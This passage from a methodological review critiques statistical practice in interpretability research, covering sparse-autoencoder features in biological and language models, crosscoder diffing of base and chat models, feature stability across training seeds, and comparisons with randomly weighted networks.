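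Random lists would still not show whether Geneformer learned the biology. Genes in the same pathway are often active in the same cells, so an SAE trained on a network with random weights might also group some of them. The atlas does not include that control.

### What happens when a feature is removed

Kendiukhov also ablated 50 well-annotated features in layer 11 and compared the change in Geneformer's output for genes in each feature's annotation with the change for all other genes. The median ratio was 2.36, and the highest was 114.5.

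A ratio above 1 is unsurprising, because a feature's annotation comes from the genes on which it is most active, and ablation affects those genes most directly. The highest ratio is also inflated because its denominator, the average change for other genes, was only 0.002. In scGPT, the median ratio was 0.98 and none of the 50 features reached 2. Kendiukhov suggests this is because the scGPT experiment used the same placeholder value for every gene's expression.

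An annotation doesn't indicate that a feature is important to the model either. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), Kendiukhov ablated 4,065 features in layer 5 one at a time and counted how many features in later layers each one affected. Of the 20 that affected the most features, 12 (60%) had an annotation, close to the 54% of all 4,065 that did.

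### The test of regulatory logic

The "minimal regulatory logic" in the atlas's title refers to transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. If Geneformer had learned which genes a factor controls, suppressing the factor should change the features that represent those genes.

Kendiukhov used existing data from cells in which researchers had suppressed one gene at a time. The test covered 100 suppressed genes, 48 of which encode transcription factors. For each gene, Kendiukhov compared the features' activations in 20 treated cells with their activations on 100,000 tokens from untreated cells. Suppressing a gene changed at least one feature in 92 of the 100 cases. But the changed features matched the known targets of only three of the 48 transcription factors (6%), far below the study's goal of 30%.

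Training the SAE on cells from several tissues raised the number of factors that passed to five, none of which were among the original three. If each factor had a 5% chance of passing by luck, 2.4 would pass on average. Five or more would pass about 9% of the time, so the results are compatible with no regulatory specificity.

But they don't establish that Geneformer lacks it. Kendiukhov argues that the model must be the bottleneck because the new SAE hardly helped, but both versions of the test used the same small samples of treated cells and the same incomplete list of known targets. The test needs a positive control, such as checking whether the raw gene expression in those 20 cells changes in a way that matches the factor's known targets. If it doesn't, we can't expect the features to match them either.

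The figure of 92 out of 100 may be too high because the test appears to treat every token as an independent observation, and 20 cells supply about 40,000 tokens (about 2,000 each). This is the same mistake as treating cells from one mouse as independent samples. Comparing random groups of 20 untreated cells with the other untreated cells would show how many features appear to respond without any suppression.

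### Matching protein features to a database

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the protein language model ESM-2 learned to predict missing amino acids from the rest of the chain. Simon and Zou (*InterPLM*, 2024) trained SAEs on all six layers of the smallest ESM-2 model. They compared each layer's 10,240 features with 433 labels from Swiss-Prot, a database that records where a protein has, for example, a binding site or a zinc finger.

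They scored each pair of feature and label by F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision was the share of a feature's activating amino acids that had the label. Recall was the share of labelled regions, or domains, in which the feature fired at least once. One feature, for example, fires on two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. Its recall is 1.1% by amino acid but 100% by domain. Counting by domain therefore raises its F1 from 0.02 to 1.

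This is reasonable, since a feature can identify a domain by a small landmark, but it makes high recall easy for long domains. A feature that fired at random on 1% of amino acids would hit about 95% of domains with 300 amino acids, so the F1 for such domains depends almost entirely on precision.

Simon and Zou tried five activation thresholds for each pair of feature and label and kept the best. A feature counted as matching a label if its F1 was above 0.5 on 25,000 proteins and again on another 25,000. With more than 22 million scores per layer, some would be high by chance, but few of those would be high again on the second set. In the best layer, 2,548 features passed.

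At most 46 neurons in a layer passed the same test. But the SAE had 32 times as many candidates, so the difference is much smaller in percentages than in counts, with about 25% of features and 14% of neurons passing. The variety of labels is better evidence for the SAE, since its features matched up to 143 labels and the neurons matched up to 15.

Simon and Zou also built a strong null model by shuffling ESM-2's weights and training new SAEs on the shuffled model. None of the new features matched a Swiss-Prot label, but hundreds were strongly associated with a single type of amino acid. The matches to biological functions therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned, though a feature for one amino acid can appear without that learning.

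An F1 of 0.5 is weak evidence of specificity, because a feature can reach it with perfect recall and a precision of only one third. Three features passed this threshold for a barrel-shaped structure in a family of bacterial transport proteins, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Simon and Zou note that only the first is specific to that family, while the other two also respond to other barrel-shaped proteins. If the third feature finds every labelled barrel, about 56% of the amino acids on which it fires are outside those barrels. Some apparent errors may be due to missing labels in Swiss-Prot. One feature fired on a protein that Swiss-Prot did not label with the expected motif, but another database confirmed that the protein had it.

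### Significant but weak predictions

A minimum score matters because nearly every feature can pass a significance test. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, tested whether a protein's local shape predicts where each feature fires. They used the same version of ESM-2 and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to all 10,240 features in a layer. In the three layers they report, 84% to 94% of features were significant.

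But between 82% and 95% of those significant features had a PR-AUC below 0.3 on held-out proteins. PR-AUC is roughly the average precision at different levels of recall. A perfect predictor scores 1 and a random one about 0.01, so a feature that scores 0.2 can be highly significant even though most of its predictions are wrong. Setlur and colleagues also distinguish statistical significance from predictive performance, and concentrate on features that score above 0.3.

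Their null model may also have made significance too easy to reach. They shuffled the positions at which a feature fired within each protein, which breaks up runs of neighbouring positions. Neighbours have similar local shapes, partly because each measurement covers 21 amino acids, so an unrelated feature that fires in runs is more likely to match a shape by chance than scattered positions are. Shifting the whole firing pattern along the protein would keep the runs intact.

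### Related proteins are not independent samples

Proteins that evolved from a common ancestor often have similar sequences, structures and functions. A feature that activates on one member of a family will probably activate on the others, and the whole family may have the same label. Ten related proteins are therefore pseudoreplicates, like ten cells from one mouse. If the feature responds to a shared property other than the labelled function, all ten will appear to support the wrong label.

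Simon and Zou divided their proteins at random, so most large families have members in both sets. A family of ten has only a 0.2% chance of falling entirely in one set. The second set therefore tests whether a feature recognises more members of familiar families, and is much weaker evidence that it recognises the same function in unrelated proteins. An open review on PREreview includes the related question of whether the proteins that activated one feature had similar sequences.

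A feature labelled with a protein family, such as tyrosine recombinases, should recognise related proteins. But if the label is a function found in many unrelated families, such as metal binding, a feature could match it by recognising only one or two large families. Setlur and colleagues reduced this problem by grouping proteins whose sequences were at least 30% identical and taking no more than one from each group.

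Yu and Olson (2026), in *VFUSE*, tested how relatedness between proteins affects a classifier that uses SAE features to distinguish hazardous proteins from harmless ones. Its AUC was 0.877 when they split the proteins at random, and 0.817 when they kept relatives of the training proteins out of the test set. The dataset is small (n = 275), and the second score had a standard deviation of 0.10 across test sets. But across ten combinations of model, layer and input, excluding these relatives lowered the score in nine and left it unchanged in one.

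They did not apply this precaution when they tested features one at a time. They used a rank-sum test on each of 12,288 features with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, and about 340 were significant in the best layer. Suppose that the proteins came in families of three, that relatives always had the same label, and that a feature's activity had a correlation of 0.5 within families. The design effect would be 2, and about 290 features unrelated to the label would pass the cut-off that selected those 340. The actual families may be smaller or less alike, and the strongest feature, with a corrected p-value of about 10⁻¹³, would easily remain significant after such an adjustment. But the count of 340 isn't reliable without a test that treats each family as one observation.

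### Did the safeguards come with the procedure?

Three of the four main studies adopted the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, but none adopted all the safeguards that geneticists use with it:

| Study | Correction for many tests | Minimum effect for a match | Null model | Treatment of related observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendiukhov's atlas | Yes, family not stated | None | None for annotations | Tokens from one cell apparently counted separately |
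| Simon and Zou | None | F1 above 0.5 | Shuffled model weights | Relatives in both sets |
| Setlur and colleagues | Yes, by layer and method | None, but a focus on PR-AUC above 0.3 | Shuffled positions | One protein per group of relatives |
| Yu and Olson | Yes, across 12,288 features | None | None for single features | Relatives kept apart only for the classifier |

Simon and Zou borrowed the least from genomics, and their study has no p-values for its matches between features and labels. Those matches are still more convincing than the atlas's annotations, because the study used a minimum score, a second set of proteins and a network with shuffled weights. The atlas's annotations have a controlled FDR but none of these checks.

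## Features said to exist only in the chat version of a model

Companies make a chat model by taking a base model, which has learned to predict general text, and training it further on conversations. To find out what this extra training added, researchers look for features that the chat model has and the base model lacks. Saying that a feature exists only in the chat model is a claim of exclusivity in which the category is a version of the model. Training a separate SAE on each version doesn't establish this claim, because a feature missing from the base model's SAE may still be present in the base model.

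### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed training a single dictionary on both models. Their crosscoder reads the two models' activations on the same text and reconstructs both from one set of features. Each feature $i$ has one activation, $f_i$, but two directions, $\mathbf{d}_i^{base}$ and $\mathbf{d}_i^{chat}$. Training minimises

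$$\|\mathbf{h}^{base} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{base}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{h}^{chat} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{chat}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\left(\|\mathbf{d}_i^{base}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_i^{chat}\|\right)$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is a model's activations, $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ is the reconstruction and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, known as an L1 penalty. If the base model lacks a concept, a base direction doesn't improve the reconstruction, so the penalty should shrink its length to zero. A score compares the two lengths:

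$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\|\mathbf{d}^{chat}\| - \|\mathbf{d}^{base}\|}{\max(\|\mathbf{d}^{chat}\|, \|\mathbf{d}^{base}\|)} + 1\right)$$

A feature with equal lengths scores 0.5, and one with no base direction scores 1.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features' relative lengths fell into "three obvious groups": shared features, and between four and five thousand specific to each model. They called the work very preliminary and reported that most of the model-specific features were hard to interpret. In the follow-up *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that such features tend to fire often and respond to several unrelated things, which one would not expect of newly learned concepts.

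### How the penalty produces false zeros

In *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues repeated the experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Of the 73,728 features, 53,569 scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and 3,176 scored at least 0.9. They called this second group "chat-only" and identified two ways a concept present in both models can end up in it.

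They call one of these complete shrinkage. Take a concept that has a fixed strength in each model whenever its feature fires, and suppose no other feature overlaps with it. As in the calculation for reasoning features, the penalty makes the feature's contribution (activation times length) smaller than the true strength by $\lambda/2$, or zero if the strength is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 2$ and a concept of strength 3 in the chat model:

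| True strength in base model | Contribution in chat model | Contribution in base model | Score | Score without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last two rows have the same score, although in one of them the base model represents the concept at a third of the chat model's strength.

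The other problem, latent decoupling, can affect concepts that are equally strong in both models. Suppose a shared feature has an activation of 2 and a length of 1 in each model, so its penalty is $\lambda \times 2 \times (1+1) = 4\lambda$. The crosscoder could replace it with two features, one with only a chat direction and one with only a base direction. Each would have a penalty of $2\lambda$, so the total penalty and the reconstruction would be unchanged, and the loss would not favour the shared feature. Splitting also requires fewer features when the two models use a concept in partly different contexts. An accurate description then needs three features, for the shared, chat-only and base-only uses, but two can represent all of these uses with the same total penalty.

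Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a "chat-only" feature and a "base-only" feature pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60% of the pairs, the two features fired mainly in different contexts. For those pairs, the chat model may have changed how it uses an existing concept rather than learned a new one.

### Latent scaling

To find the false zeros, Minder and colleagues took each chat-only feature's chat direction and measured how much of it was present in the base model after all. This method, latent scaling, finds the number $\beta$ that minimises

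$$\sum_i \left\|\beta f(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}^{chat} - \mathbf{y}_i\right\|^2$$

over a large sample of tokens $x_i$. They calculated it for two choices of the target $\mathbf{y}$ in each model, and divided the base model's $\beta$ by the chat model's:

- For the error ratio, the target is whatever the other features leave unexplained. A high ratio indicates complete shrinkage.
- For the reconstruction ratio, the target is the crosscoder's reconstruction. A high ratio indicates latent decoupling, because other features are supplying the concept in the base model.

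In the third row of the table, the feature's contribution in the chat model is 2, and the unexplained activity is 1 in the base model and 3 in the chat model. The values of $\beta$ are therefore 0.5 and 1.5, and the error ratio is 1/3, which is the true ratio of strengths. In the fourth row, the error ratio is zero. A decoupled feature can also have an error ratio near zero, because its base-only twin leaves nothing unexplained, so both ratios are needed.

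Minder and colleagues called a feature "chat-specific" only if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5. A feature with an error ratio of 0.197 ranked 404th of 3,176, so at most about 13% met both conditions. 2,132 of the features (67%) were false even under a much looser standard, which counts a feature as false only if its ratio is above 0.6.

The cut-offs are a judgement, but separate evidence indicates that the ratios measure something real. Minder and colleagues added sets of features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and compared the output with the chat model's own using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Over nine tokens near the start of the response, the divergence was 1.05 with no features added. Adding the half of the chat-only features with the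 highest $\Delta$ reduced it to 0.74, but adding the half with the lowest $\Delta$ reduced it to 0.62. A higher $\Delta$ therefore did not mean a more important feature within the chat-only group, but ranking the same features by latent scaling did identify the more important half.

### A different sparsity rule

The alternative is a BatchTopK crosscoder. It has no penalty on length, so nothing discourages a base direction that improves the reconstruction. It keeps only the largest activations in each batch of text, here an average of 100 per token, and sets the rest to zero. This limit on active features also discourages decoupling, because splitting a shared concept uses two features instead of one.

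On Gemma 2 2B, this version found 134 chat-only features. From the ranks that Minder and colleagues report for individual features, at least 125 of these must have passed both cut-offs. They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models, two of which tested narrower kinds of training:

| Later model in each pair | Features labelled new, L1 | Of these, false | Features labelled new, BatchTopK | Of these, false |
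|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

"False" here means a ratio above 0.6. In the last two rows, BatchTopK had no false positives because it found nothing, which doesn't show that the medical or reasoning training added nothing. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several methods on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. A BatchTopK crosscoder found a feature related to the fine-tuning in only five.

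Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, explain why BatchTopK misses some changes. A shared feature improves two reconstructions while taking up one place in the dictionary, so a feature specific to one model has to be unusually important to compete for a place. They also trained an ordinary SAE on the difference between the two models' activations, and it found many more chat-specific features. Its reconstruction recovered 88% of the difference in the models' outputs, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. Neither 3,176 nor 134 is therefore a count of what chat training added.

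*Delta-Crosscoder* found relevant features in all ten models by reserving part of the dictionary for differences. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a variant with dedicated features to compare unrelated models such as Llama and Qwen. Reserving space helps to find candidates, but when the design assigns a feature to one model, that isn't evidence that the other model lacks the concept. Both studies check candidates by steering, which tests whether they affect the output, not whether they are absent from the other model.

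### What the surviving features establish

Some of the 134 features look convincing. One had an activation of 48 on a claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and zero on the claim that it is in Paris. Another had an activation of 76 on a request for bomb-making instructions and zero on three other provocative messages. When Minder and colleagues added that feature's direction to a question about making cheese, the model at first refused to give instructions.

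But passing the test shows only that the chat direction explains little of the base model's activity, in one layer, on the text where the feature fires. The base model could represent false claims in another direction or layer.

Chat models receive conversations with special markers at the start and end of each turn, which may also be a lexical confound. Most of the features with low ratios fire mainly on these markers, and one that responds after the model has refused a request has 97% of its activations there. The base model presumably saw few such markers in training, so some of the difference may come from the unfamiliar format. Presenting the same conversations with ordinary labels such as "User" and "Assistant" would help show how much. This concern applies less to the feature for false claims, which has only 16% of its activations on the markers.

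### A measured zero in genomics

Geneticists have a similar problem when they measure gene activity in single cells. Suppose an experiment captures 10% of the RNA molecules in each cell. If a cell contains five RNA molecules from a gene, the recorded count for that gene will be zero with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%. Concluding that the gene is switched off would usually be a mistake, so geneticists have to consider how much RNA the method could have detected.

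Measuring more cells helps with this problem because the missing molecules are largely random. Using more text doesn't help with complete shrinkage, because the penalty removes the same weak signals every time. In the simple example above, the crosscoder's detection limit stays at $\lambda/2$.

The gap between the groups in the histogram doesn't validate the threshold either. Suppose many concepts all have strength 3 in the chat model and strengths spread evenly from 0 to 3 in the base model, so the population has no distinct groups. With $\lambda = 2$, a third of the features would still score exactly 1 and look like a separate group of chat-only features. Because the measuring method can produce a clear separation, the separation needs to be checked against a quantity that the method did not affect.

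A threshold that works for one method may also be wrong for another. The BatchTopK crosscoder had 301 features with both ratios below 0.2, a stricter standard than the one for "chat-specific". Only 134 features scored above the old threshold of 0.9, so at least 167 features that appear to be chat-specific did not pass it.

### Does the feature come back after retraining?

Even a feature that passes every test on one dictionary may not appear in another. A random seed determines an SAE's starting weights, among other things. An early study, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), reported that SAE training was robust across two seeds, but later results gave less support for this.

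In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both saw the same text in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. An algorithm paired features across the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, once using the weights that detect each feature and once using the direction each feature contributes. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this measure, 42% of the features were shared. For an SAE with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

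Even with nine SAEs trained from different seeds on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these had good descriptions, including a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a feature can be interpretable even if another SAE wouldn't find it.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights. For each of an SAE's 16,384 features, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature with a similar direction (cosine at least 0.7). On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of them. About 52% of features were stable, with matches in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% were unstable, with matches in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled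 off at about 8%.

The 75% average and Paulo and Belrose's 42% both measure roughly the chance that a feature has a match in another run. The models and layers differ, and the newer study doesn't compare the weights that detect features. It also uses smaller dictionaries, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less. SAE features have no single stability rate, so a rate measured in one setting can't be assumed to hold in another.

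Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features, taken together, occupy much the same region of activation space in every run, even though the individual directions change, so these features aren't necessarily noise. They used artificial data made from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane, to show how this can happen. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Each SAE recovered the plane but divided it differently. In such cases, a claim about the region could hold even if a claim about one feature doesn't.

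The unstable features in GPT-2 also had less effect on the model's predictions and more often responded to fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features. A search for a category defined by spelling may therefore be more likely to pick unstable features.

### Replicates of an estimated dictionary

Running new texts through an SAE can test whether one of its features responds to the category beyond the original sample, but not whether another SAE would have that feature. Testing the latter requires training more SAEs, because each training run counts as one independent observation, even if 10,000 texts are passed through the resulting SAE.

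A few runs can rule out very unstable features. A feature that reappeared in only half of all runs would reappear in all of five new runs about 3% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that a feature reappears in at least 95% of runs requires it to reappear in 59 runs in a row.

Features that match in direction may still respond to different texts, however. Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are far closer than chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but they are still about 46 degrees apart. A stronger replication would repeat the whole search in each new dictionary, with the same minimum effect size, and count how often it finds a feature that passes on held-out text.

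The runs also have to be independent. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the team's public SAE collection for Gemma 2, started from the same random seed. Similar features in two of those SAEs may partly reflect the shared seed.

Retraining can't reveal a bias that every run shares. The L1 penalty produced the false chat-only features, yet SAEs trained with it were the most stable in Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, with 76% to 81% of features stable and fewer than 1% unstable, though they reconstructed the activations less accurately. The artefact also replicated in a separately trained crosscoder. Minder and colleagues examined an L1 crosscoder that another team had trained on the same Gemma models, with fewer than a quarter as many features. About 18% of its chat-only features had reconstruction ratios typical of shared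 features, almost exactly the same proportion as in their own L1 crosscoder.

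## Category features found in networks with random weights

Retraining an SAE shows whether a feature depends on the SAE's starting weights, but not whether it depends on anything the model learned. Researchers can test that by repeating the analysis on a network with the same design but random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, but it still passes on information about its input, so its units can separate categories far better than chance.

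### How an untrained unit separates French from English

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding, which is the same wherever the token appears. Even random embeddings differ from word to word, and random layers turn them into different activations.

Suppose a neuron gives every word a random number from a standard normal distribution, and French and English have no words in common. A few very frequent words make up much of any text, so two words picked at random from one language will be the same about 1% of the time. The neuron's average for a language therefore depends heavily on the numbers assigned to those few words. Its averages for French and English typically differ by about √(0.01 + 0.01), or 0.14. If each text has 200 words, the averages of texts in the same language vary with a standard deviation of about 1/√200, or 0.07. A typical neuron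 therefore has an absolute Cohen's d of about 2, and roughly 70% of neurons have one above 0.8.

These associations are real, in that they would replicate on new texts and disappear if someone shuffled the language labels, even though the network has learned nothing about French.

Random weights are less likely to produce strong selectivity. A neuron with random weights that fires whenever its value is positive will fire on 40% to 60% of the words in most languages, which makes it far less selective than a neuron that fires on 60% of French tokens and 6% of all others.

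*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a similar pattern in real models. It reports a search for features among the raw dimensions of three language models, repeated with random weights. The average AUC was 0.76 to 0.84 in the trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 in the random ones. The random models therefore had 36% to 52% of their trained counterparts' margin over chance. But with an AUC cut-off of 0.75, the search found none of 175 features in two of the random models and 11 in the third.

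### Describing the features of a random network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four altered versions:

- In the first, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the original.
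- In the second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings.
- In the third, they used the model's saved weights from before its first training step.
- In the fourth, a control, they kept the trained layers but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so the input carried no information about which words were in the text.

They sampled 100 features from each SAE. A larger language model wrote a description of each feature from its strongest examples. The model then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones where the feature fired. The score was the AUC of these judgements.

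In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped at every layer tested, while the control stayed near chance. The trained and random scores were further apart in the smallest model. This may explain why Bricken and colleagues, who used a one-layer model, found that such scores separated trained from random networks.

The examples show how a random network can score so well. One feature from a fully randomised model fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its automatically generated description was about people or entities with authority over something. Another feature fired on "Christian" in both "Christian leaders" and the name Hans Christian Andersen, so a search for religion features could easily select it.

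To tell these word detectors from more abstract features, Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each feature's activation across the tokens in its strongest examples. LAPE also uses entropy, but across languages. A feature that fires only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 2.08. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random ones it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

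High entropy alone doesn't make a feature abstract, because the control's features had consistently high entropy but made no sense. In the random networks, features that fired on many different tokens tended to have poor descriptions. Only the trained network had a group of features that fired on many tokens and also had accurate descriptions. A feature for French or for reasoning would have to belong to this group, since a detector of one token has very low recall for any broad category. Simon and Zou found a similar division in a protein model with shuffled weights, which had features for single amino acids but none for biological functions.

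Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why random networks have such describable features. The first is that random layers preserve structure already in the text. If an input $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$ is a sum of a few directions, one for each item present, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $(WD)\mathbf{z}$, which represents the same items with new directions that an SAE can still find. The second is that random layers make activations look sparser than their inputs. Experiments on artificial data gave some support to both reasons, and the researchers leave open which matters more.

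### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The result came from testing many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that finds an explanation in a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. Its first example uses BERT, an early Google language model, with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged each layer's activations over each sentence. They then tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with sentiment. Some correlations were significant at 0.05 without correction for multiple comparisons, though the researchers don't expect these to survive a Bonferroni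 or Benjamini-Hochberg correction. A probe trained on a whole layer also predicted sentiment with some success.

The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

| Failure | What goes wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the random seed or the number of tests | Correction for many tests, more data, more seeds |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits the network badly | Reporting the remaining error, trying other kinds of explanation |
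| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | More varied interventions, or stricter limits on what counts as an explanation |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The study measures something other than what it claims | Comparison with random networks |

Correcting for multiple tests removes only part of the first problem. Reporting the probe's success on BERT with random weights as evidence that BERT computes sentiment would be an example of the fourth problem, because a random network can preserve information about whether a review contains the word "awful".

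The paper treats non-identifiability as the most fundamental of the four problems. In its simplest example, a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation that includes only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that includes only B. A researcher can distinguish the two explanations by intervening on the network, but not by testing more inputs. If the researcher forces A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that includes only B predicts 0.

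### Probes compared with 100 random networks

The paper's appendix proposes a test to replace the comparison with guessing. A researcher runs the same analysis on $B$ random networks and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

The researchers applied this to three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks:

- For sentiment in 1,000 film-review sentences, every layer of trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks.
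- For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did.
- For the latitude and longitude of named places, they used Pythia 160M and kept the trained embeddings in the random networks. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers were about 25 standard deviations above the random ones.

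BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, though it never became significant. Averaging over a whole sentence also helps a random network, because the average preserves much of the information about which words occurred. A trained network might do better on sentences such as "not as awful as I expected", but few reviews depend on such phrases.

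The test works well for one score per network, but poorly for individual features. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. A Bonferroni correction for 16,384 features at the 0.05 level would require about 330,000 random networks. A given feature in a trained network also has no counterpart in a random one. A more practical method is to record the highest score of any feature in each random network. If a feature in the trained network beats the highest score from each of 19 random networks, its p-value is 0.05 after accounting for all the features tested.

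### Faces in untrained image networks

Vision researchers disagree about whether random networks have category-selective units. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) examined 43,264 units in one layer of AlexNet with random weights. On average, about 250 responded more to faces than to other images at an uncorrected threshold of 0.001, while about 22 would do so by chance. The selected units also responded more to new faces than to other images, so multiple testing can't explain the whole result.

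Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, used a much stricter standard, which required a unit to respond more to its category than to every other category, with a t-statistic above 7. Trained networks reliably had such units for faces, bodies and scenes. None of 20 untrained networks met the standard across these categories. With the threshold lowered to 3, some units in untrained networks passed, but their selectivity did not consistently carry over to new images.

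The two studies disagree about how well weak selectivity generalises, but they are compatible on the main point because Baek and colleagues' units only had to pass a test of association. As in the French and English example, random weights can produce many associations without strong selectivity.

### A baseline that trained neurons easily beat

In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) found a very large difference between trained neurons and a random baseline. They trained small networks, each with one layer of 4,096 neurons, on artificial data. In the first experiment, each example had 60 input numbers and came from one of 25 clusters. For cluster $c$, input $c$ was high and input $25 + c$ determined the correct output. The last ten inputs were irrelevant. The networks learned to predict the output without any cluster labels.

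A neuron's specialisation for a cluster depends on how much of its weight is on that cluster's two inputs:

$$S_c = \frac{\sqrt{w_c^2 + w_{25+c}^2}}{\|\mathbf{w}\|}$$

They called a neuron specialised if its highest $S_c$ was at least 0.9, meaning at least 81% of its squared weight was on the two inputs of one cluster. For these neurons, they also measured the share of total squared activation that came from that cluster.

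To build the null model, they took each trained neuron that mattered to the output and measured the overall size of its weights on the first 25 inputs and on the next 25. They kept these two sizes but chose a random direction for the weights within each group. This spreads a neuron's weight over all the clusters, so each cluster gets about 4% of the squared weight in each group. They repeated this 5,000 times for every trained network.

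| Activation function | Specialised neurons, trained | Specialised neurons, random orientation | Specialised neurons with over half their activation on one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 15.7% | 0% | 65.7% |
| GELU | 77.7% | 0% | 45.7% |
| ReGLU | 44.3% | 0% | 95.6% |
| SwiGLU | 57.7% | 0% | 71.8% |

No randomised version matched its trained network's specialisation, so chance can't explain it, even if training had determined how much weight each neuron put on each group of inputs.

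The activation evidence uses a weaker baseline. Abedsoltan and colleagues compare the share of a neuron's activation that falls on its own cluster with 4%, the share for a neuron that fires equally on all 25 clusters. But they measured this only in neurons whose weights already pointed towards that cluster, so a figure above 4% is unsurprising. The size of the effect is more convincing. In another experiment, with 50 clusters, 99.5% of the specialised ReLU neurons had over half their activation on one cluster. So training can produce highly selective neurons when the data consist of well-separated clusters, but we can't infer from this how common such neurons are in language models.

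These results don't conflict with Heap and colleagues' findings. Random layers can preserve information about an input's cluster or word, but they spread it over many neurons, so a test that requires one neuron to isolate a cluster will show a large benefit from training. Heap and colleagues trained an SAE on each random network, and the SAE could combine the scattered information about a word into a single feature.

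### Choosing what to randomise

Another option is to keep the trained network and randomise part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma 2 2B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. For each concept, such as a language or a profession, they picked the most strongly associated of an SAE's 73,728 features and trained a classifier on that feature alone. In one comparison, accuracy was 0.70 with a fully trained SAE and 0.65 with an SAE whose features fired according to fixed random directions. Guessing would give 0.50. With so many candidates, some random directions will match a concept by chance, so 0.65 is a fairer baseline than 0.50 for a feature chosen this way.

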